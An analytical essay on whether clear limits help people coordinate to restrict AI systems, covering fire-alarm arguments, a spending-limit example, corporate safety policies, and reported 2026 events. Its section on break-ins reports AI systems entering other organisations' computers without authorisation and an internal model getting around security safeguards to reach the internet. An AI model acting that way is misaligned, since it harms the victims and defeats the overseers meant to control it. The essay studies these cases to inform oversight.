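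Yudkowsky predicted in an essay that some sceptical researchers would believe AGI was near only once an AI seemed smart in conversation. A reader later commented that ChatGPT did seem smart in conversation, and asked whether it was therefore already AGI. The sign had appeared, at least for that reader, but it did not settle the argument about AGI.

He also suggests a way for people to examine their own hesitation. Someone who sees an even chance of AGI within a certain number of years, but feels too uncertain to act, can imagine that everyone else gives the same odds and agrees on what to do. If acting then feels much easier, the uncertainty was about other people, not about AI. This resembles the test of a public signal that adds no new facts, but because it is imagined, it shows only how people think they would behave.

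Yudkowsky was writing about the approach of AGI, but by inference his argument also applies to the permissions given to systems already in use. If a bank lets software approve larger loans, one person can call it a loss of control and another an ordinary efficiency gain, and neither can be sure what others will think.

### Alarms that people build

Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the technology's risks, replies that even real fire alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky describes (Grace 2021). She describes a later version of the smoke experiment in which a smoke alarm was also ringing, and people sitting with calm actors still stayed in the room. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals despite the alarms.

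She thinks alarms mostly help in other ways, by waking people up, giving them a reason to leave that doesn't depend on their own judgement, or showing them that someone in authority expects them to go. She admits this is partly guesswork, but it weakens the case that common knowledge is what's missing.

The original experiment is also an imperfect model of resistance to a ruler. A person can walk out of a smoky room and be safe even if nobody follows. The students who stayed said they hadn't thought there was a fire. Many took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a gas meant to make them answer truthfully. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people were slower to help a stranger having a seizure if they believed that others could hear it too. Nobody could see how they responded, so embarrassment can't easily explain the delay. The students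 in the smoky room may therefore have been relying on one another to judge the danger or to deal with it.

Grace says concern usually builds gradually. For example, someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, a second person says yes, and a third goes to look. Whoever leaves first makes it easier for the next person to leave. She mentions that smaller groups had raised the problem of the hole in the ozone layer before a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences led to bans on the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, also began with a few researchers and grew despite opposition from others.

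A reader commenting on Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* saw little evidence that people coordinate well before a disaster unless something creates common knowledge, and listed Covid-19, the Challenger space shuttle and the Chernobyl reactor as failures. Neither list can settle the dispute, because each writer chose examples that suited their argument. The disasters also had different causes, and some of the people who might have prevented them may simply have misjudged the danger.

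Grace's account matches the version of the ten-limits example in which early protesters stayed in public view and others joined them one by one. By the same reasoning, the process she describes should fail if a company's staff can't tell outsiders what they have seen, or if those who speak up lose their jobs before others join them.

Her most practical point is that overseers could build a fire alarm for AI. They could choose measurable thresholds in advance, get respected authorities to agree on the precautions that should follow, and publish how close AI systems are to those thresholds. People who write a rule long before an emergency don't have to worry about looking frightened. She also suggests that companies appoint the equivalent of a fire warden, with the authority to order a project to stop.

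Yudkowsky doubted that people would agree on such an alarm. He expected that if one person proposed an alarm, the next would propose something completely different. Schelling's players had the same trouble when they tried to meet at one of many crossroads. AI companies have since written their own thresholds, but a threshold that only one company uses gives its rivals no reason to stop.

### Lines that already exist

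The way software works gives some reason for optimism. A system either can send a payment or it can't, and a computer can record who gave it that ability and when. "No AI system may send money without a person's approval" is about as clear as a limit on presidential terms. Owners can set such a limit before they switch the system on, and they can often withdraw a permission the same day, without organising a protest or persuading an army to change sides. These are general observations about software, and they don't show how often companies keep good records or use them. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar public measures, such as how much money AI systems spend without supervision and what fraction of major corporate decisions they make.

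The law provides another clear line. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 make it a crime to access someone else's computer without authorisation. Most people can understand a break-in, and the victim has good reason to publicise it.

This line doesn't cover access that somebody has granted. In *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, the US Supreme Court considered a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The court decided that he had not broken the 1986 act, because his job entitled him to use the database. When AI gains authority one permission at a time, somebody has granted all of its access. Both laws also depend on what a person knew or intended, which may be hard to establish when software chose the action.

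Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out opposition. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback loops that worsen the danger, but none in which alarmed people resist. He argues that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, if people expect powerful AI, they might cause a political upheaval before it arrives, which he calls a social singularity.

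Jedlička is right that the story gives resistance little chance of success, but Kulveit and colleagues do address it, arguing that people who resist the pressure to use AI will lose out to those who don't. The two sides differ mainly over whether opponents can organise before that happens. Jedlička uses his historical comparisons chiefly to suggest possibilities, so they can't show that opposition to AI would win. Opponents might also focus on the wrong issue. Like the Hungarians who marched against the internet tax, people may protest against lost jobs while ignoring a dull change in what an AI system may do without human approval.

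### An AI agent with a spending limit

Small permissions can add up even when every record is available. In a hypothetical company with five departments, an AI agent can buy supplies without asking, up to $10,000 an order. Over two years, the company raises this limit ten times, by $10,000 each time. Any department's manager can approve an increase, and each of the five approves two because her department has orders just above the current limit.

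Each rise in the limit saves the department that approves it $10,000 a year in staff time. But a mistaken or fraudulent order can cost more as the limit goes up. Suppose that after *n* rises the company expects to lose *n*² thousand dollars a year to such orders, and that the five departments share the loss equally.

| Rise | New limit | Yearly saving for the approving department | Added yearly loss for the company | Each department's share of the added loss |
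|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $20,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $200 |
| 5th | $60,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $1,800 |
| 6th | $70,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 | $2,200 |
| 10th | $110,000 | $10,000 | $19,000 | $3,800 |

A manager who judges only the latest rise by its effect on her own department always approves it, because even the tenth saves her $10,000 and costs her $3,800. For the company, every rise from the sixth onwards costs more than it saves. After all ten, the company saves $100,000 a year and expects to lose the same amount, so the managers would have had no reason to accept one proposal to go straight from $10,000 to $110,000. If they had stopped at five, with one rise each, the company would have been $25,000 a year better off, or $5,000 for each department.

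Now suppose a manager can approve rises only up to $60,000, and any higher rise needs a joint vote. The sixth rise would gain the manager who wants it $7,800 but lose the other four $2,200 each, so they vote it down. The cap allows the five useful rises and stops the five harmful ones.

Under a simple majority rule, however, three managers can agree to support one another's requests and pass the next three rises. Each of the three gains $10,000 and pays $7,800 as her share of the added losses, while the other two pay $7,800 and get nothing. The majority can thus exploit the minority even without a ruler to divide them. Requiring four votes out of five prevents this deal, because four managers who each wanted a rise would each pay $11,200 to gain $10,000.

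The cap works because the vote is binding. If the company only announced $60,000 as a sensible limit, everyone would know the limit, but each manager would still gain by exceeding it. The cap also has to apply to total spending, or a department could split one large order into several small ones.

The agent in this example need not want more power. In the models of backsliding, a leader plans the steps, but here the managers take every step themselves for ordinary reasons. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that people and institutions across society may give up control just by following their own incentives.

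### One switch or several

Suppose instead that a finance director cares about the whole company and can lower the agent's limit by herself. She doesn't need to guess what anyone else will do. She only has to notice that the expected losses now exceed the savings, which she could see from a running total. She could still miss it if she looked at each increase in the limit separately, or if all her information came from the agent.

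Her switch is less useful if the company can't manage without the agent. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop training people for work that AI may soon do, which makes them more dependent on AI when it arrives. Suppose the company has closed its purchasing office. Reopening it would cost $12,000 a year, shared by the departments that used it, and each department that stopped using the agent would avoid $5,000 a year in expected losses. Two departments would pay $6,000 each, more than they would save, but three would pay $4,000 each. If the managers make the decision, each should leave the agent only if she expects at least two others to do the same.

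The managers now have a coordination problem, and a bright line could help. They might agree in advance that everyone will go back to the purchasing office if the agent's mistakes cost more than $50,000 in any three months. Once the mistakes pass that limit, each manager has reason to expect the others to switch back, and switching is then in her own interest. The two delivery companies couldn't rely on such an agreement alone, because each would gain by carrying on while the other stopped.

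| Who can restrict the AI system | Main obstacle | What would help | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer who can manage without it | Noticing how much authority has built up | A running total of permissions and losses | Inference |
| One overseer who depends on it | The price of stopping | Keeping people who can do the work | Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of skills; the remedy is an inference |
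| Several overseers who each want to stop if the others do | Doubt about the others | A trigger agreed in advance | Inference from coordination theory; Grace proposes triggers mainly to overcome social pressure |
| Rivals who gain by carrying on while others stop | The temptation to cheat | A binding rule and outside inspection | Kulveit and colleagues describe the competition and call for regulation; the case for inspection is an inference |

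A regulator can sometimes spare overseers the need to coordinate by ordering every firm to stop at once. This doesn't work across borders, where no authority can give the same order to rival states. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that relying on the state to protect people from AI moves the problem to the state. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies, and uses their systems to collect those taxes, would lose much of its revenue if it turned those systems off.

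## What happened when limits on AI systems were tested in 2026?

AI systems from four companies broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. Several of these companies already had written rules about when an AI system would be too dangerous to develop or release, and campaigners had asked governments to agree on such rules by the end of the year. These events test whether clear limits help overseers act together. The test is rough because nobody planned it, the companies controlled much of what the public learned, and they were competing for customers, staff and investors.

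### A call for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the economist Daron Acemoğlu and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI.

The campaigners left the choice of limits to scientists and diplomats. They offered examples without endorsing any, and some were much clearer than others. One would forbid governments to let AI launch nuclear weapons. This limit is clear because a launch either needs a person's decision or doesn't. The United States and China accepted the principle in 2024. Another would forbid the uncontrolled release of AI agents that find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. This limit is less clear because two experts could examine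 the same agent and disagree about whether it was that fast.

The campaigners report that the same six concerns kept coming up in their workshops, including cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and loss of control. But people can agree that cyberattacks are a danger without agreeing on which systems nobody should release.

On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched a statement that 22 political leaders endorsed. The leaders asked UN members to consider an institution that would bring governments together whenever an AI system crossed a defined threshold. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they did not specify the thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

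Separate talks in Geneva on weapons that select and attack targets without human control ended on 21 November. Most countries supported work on a treaty, but the talks ended with an agreement to keep talking for two more years. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger terms. Two days after the talks ended, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even if governments meet his deadline, the framework could come almost a year after the campaigners' deadline.

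Governments never agreed on a bright line, so these efforts can't show that one failed. But clearer wording would not have removed US opposition. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, though he added that his government would watch the technology closely and seek to lead safely, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Because the leading developers are American companies, a limit would need help from the United States, which would have to consider it worth defending.

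### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause if a system was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise had an exception. At first, a footnote let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version of the policy let it do so whenever a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

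Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains the promise. Anthropic blamed "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates the steps it will take whatever its rivals do from stronger ones that it recommends to the whole industry. It aims to follow the stronger ones if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

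Whether this is a coordination problem depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose two developers are each considering a pause. If both pause, each avoids harm worth 8. If only one pauses, each avoids harm worth 1, because the other developer's systems remain dangerous. A developer that pauses loses 1 from the delay, and if it pauses alone, it also loses business worth 5 to its rival. The table shows what one developer gains or loses compared with nobody pausing.

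| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 7 | −5 |
| Developer carries on | 6 | 0 |

Each developer would rather pause if the other does, so they face a coordination problem. But each should pause only if the chance that its rival will also pause is more than five in six.

Now suppose that each pause avoids harm worth 4 to both developers, whatever the other does. A developer still gets 7 from a joint pause, but it gets 9 by carrying on while its rival pauses. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a developer does better by carrying on even if it is certain that its rival will pause. Anthropic's claim that the weakest protections set the pace fits the table better than it fits this case. If the claim is right, it is reasonable to promise to pause when others do, but not to promise to pause alone.

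The second reason Anthropic gave was that it could not specify far in advance which tests would show that a system had passed a threshold. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, the company had continued to find this hard to determine in practice. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A limit written as a yes-or-no rule becomes a matter of degree when test results are ambiguous and the company that would have to stop also judges whether the limit has been reached.

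Williams and Freund were unhappy about the change at first, because a pause would have signalled that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have pushed others to solve the collective problem. They doubt that a published report admitting to unacceptable risks would have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They argue that a company that believes in a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. But they had never thought a pause likely, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its systems, including some it uses only internally.

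The policy was voluntary, so Anthropic could rewrite it without anyone else's consent. Some people said they had lost trust in the company, but they had no way to hold it to the old text.

### OpenAI reaches its own threshold

OpenAI has a similar policy, its Preparedness Framework. The red-lines campaigners quote its rule that OpenAI must "halt further development" of systems with a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks until it has specified safeguards that meet a critical standard.

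On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. It began releasing the model two days later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

The rule permitted this as long as OpenAI had settled on adequate safeguards by then. It treats the danger as depending on both the model's abilities and its safeguards, and the restrictions on the public version reflect that. The threshold therefore seems to have affected what OpenAI released. But the rule bound only OpenAI, which also decided whether the model had crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. An outsider who thought the safeguards inadequate could not point to an obvious breach.

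Later that month OpenAI stopped the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

### Break-ins

KTVU, a television station in California, lists the main cases in which AI systems went beyond what people had authorised. Most happened while companies were testing how well their systems could carry out cyberattacks.

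| AI system | What it did without permission | Who found out | When the public learned | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Entered the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company | Hugging Face detected an intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its own AI | July | OpenAI announced its role on 21 July |
| Anthropic's Claude | Entered the systems of three organisations | Anthropic, by reviewing 141,000 test runs | 30 July | Anthropic announced the break-ins but did not name the victims |
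| Meta's Muse | Entered another company's systems | Not reported | 5 August | Meta said an outside firm's test had been set up wrongly |
| Google's Gemini | Entered the systems of three companies in May | Not reported | 18 September | Google disclosed the cases after the Wall Street Journal asked about them |
| Unknown, possibly OpenAI's agents | Tried to enter a Canadian government website | Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI | 28 September | Transluce published its findings but did not confidently blame OpenAI |

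The line in these cases was the old legal one against entering someone else's computer without permission, so nobody had to decide how capable an AI system was or agree on a new rule. Meta explained how the break-in had happened, not whether its system had been entitled to enter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading AI company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to them, rather than treating it as a rival's mistake.

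People still disagreed about who had crossed the line. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that the break-ins could reflect either a technology nobody controls or ordinary negligence across the industry. If the companies were careless, overseers should punish them and demand better tests. If AI systems exceed their authority even when their developers are careful, overseers have more reason to take some of that authority away. People can therefore be certain that a breach took place and still not know which response others will support.

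Some news reports also obscured what had happened. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described the Hugging Face case as an agent misbehaving in a joint project between the two companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* called it an experiment. A reader of either article might not have realised that one company's AI had broken into another company.

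Even a clear breach can stay hidden for months. In the Google case, the break-ins took place in May, but Google did not disclose them until September. Until then, customers and regulators who did not know about them had no reason to act. OpenAI could not have kept its case entirely secret, because Hugging Face had found the intrusion into its own systems.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins between 21 July and 5 August. The first announcement probably led the others to search their records, or made it less embarrassing to admit a break-in. This would fit Grace's account of how concern spreads, in which the first person to leave a smoky room makes it easier for the next to leave. But the dates alone don't rule out that each company was already investigating.

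### One company at a time

In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. In its 30 November essay *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

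On the same day, Anthropic announced a delay of its own, having put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to make it more reliably behave as intended. He stressed that no incident had prompted the delay.

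The delay was partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

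*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead if it paused alone for six weeks, but would keep its lead if its rivals paused for the same six weeks.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused at different times and gave different reasons. By the reasoning in the example of the two developers, neither should have paused unless it was at least 83% sure the other would too. But that example leaves out what a developer gains from its own caution. A company whose agents break into other businesses can face lawsuits, and one with weak security can have its most valuable model stolen. If pausing also saved a developer 6 in such losses, it would gain 1 by pausing alone and 13 by pausing with its rival, so it should pause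 whatever the rival did. The two pauses are therefore better evidence that the companies had their own reasons than that they were responding to each other.

### Promises that rivals matched

Amodei's September essay proposed something closer to joint action. He wanted developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, and he set out three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
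2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the remaining steps depend on other people. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised to admit such evaluators too, but he did not endorse the whole plan. Neither did Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but doubted that research would slow down, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought companies might instead hold back new abilities from the public.

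At the end of September, the leaders of six technology companies joined Trump in signing a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). This was the closest the industry came to joint action, since rivals publicly made the same promises on the same day. That made the promises common knowledge, but the accord is voluntary, and no company could tell from the signing whether the others would comply.

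Embedded evaluators could help a developer judge whether its rival is keeping to a joint pause they have agreed to. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 70% chance that the rival is, but needs a chance of 83% to justify keeping to the pause itself. If the evaluators would catch three out of four cheats and have reported none, the chance rises to about 90%, and the developer should keep to the pause. If they would catch only one in three, the chance rises to just 78%, and the developer should not.

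How much the evaluators can see is therefore crucial. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the promises but thinks neither company has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both want to protect trade secrets.

Companies would find it harder to agree to slow down than to agree to admit evaluators. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties and would need the government's support. Competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint pause might count as such an agreement.

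### New lines for 2027

By November, Amodei was asking for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic adopted an experimental version of that limit. After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

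Everyone can count 14 days. But somebody has to decide whether a model advances the frontier, and for now that is Anthropic.

OpenAI's essay proposed a series of thresholds that no developer could pass without showing adequate safeguards. OpenAI wants to base them mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5, and a lower figure means better predictions. OpenAI has decided to publish its own figures, although they could help its competitors.

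The advantage of a published perplexity threshold over a company's private judgement is that all developers would see when one of them had crossed it, provided they tested their models on the same text in the same way. But perplexity falls gradually, with no obvious place to set a limit, so developers would first have to choose a figure and persuade one another to respect it. OpenAI did not suggest one. Perplexity also doesn't show whether a model will break into another company's computers. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, and it concedes that applying such standards will take some judgement.

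A government could impose a figure on every developer within its borders. But Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports. China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. If each government were willing to slow down provided the other did, a shared threshold might help them coordinate. Trump's words, though, suggest that he prefers to go faster whatever China does. The two governments did take steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help both learn of a breach at about the same time, but it would not oblige either to respond.

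### Law, money and reputation

The ban on entering other people's computers came closer to working as a bright line than any other limit tested in 2026. The Hugging Face case led the head of a rival company to propose a remedy, which OpenAI then adopted. The companies' own capability thresholds prompted no similar response. But several other motives could explain the responses to the Hugging Face case.

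One is fear of the law. A company whose AI breaks into someone's computers may have to defend itself in court, so it has good reason to investigate and admit what happened, regardless of what its rivals do. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, had begun an investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face case. That investigation may have influenced what the companies did afterwards.

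Companies may also copy one another's precautions to compete for staff. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Altman could have made his pledge to compete for staff, in which case OpenAI did not need to believe that anyone else would keep the promise.

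Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more suspicious. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower one. A company in the lead may gain from rules that stop others from catching up, and a reputation for caution may please investors. This explanation fits the September essay better than the November delay. Anthropic had already sold its shares when it announced the delay, and a leader loses some of its advantage if it delays and its competitors don't. A reputation for caution could still help it with customers and lawmakers.

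A company with no incident of its own that stopped because its rivals had promised to stop too would be better evidence for coordination. Anthropic had no new incident in November, but Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard the company had set for itself, not to an agreement with its rivals.

Investors could also have restrained the companies by refusing them money. Anthropic admitted on 30 July that its systems had broken into three organisations. On 19 November it made its stock market debut after raising $81 billion, the largest such share sale on record. The buyers may have thought the break-ins mattered little compared with the profits they expected. If so, knowing what other investors thought of the break-ins would not have stopped them from buying.
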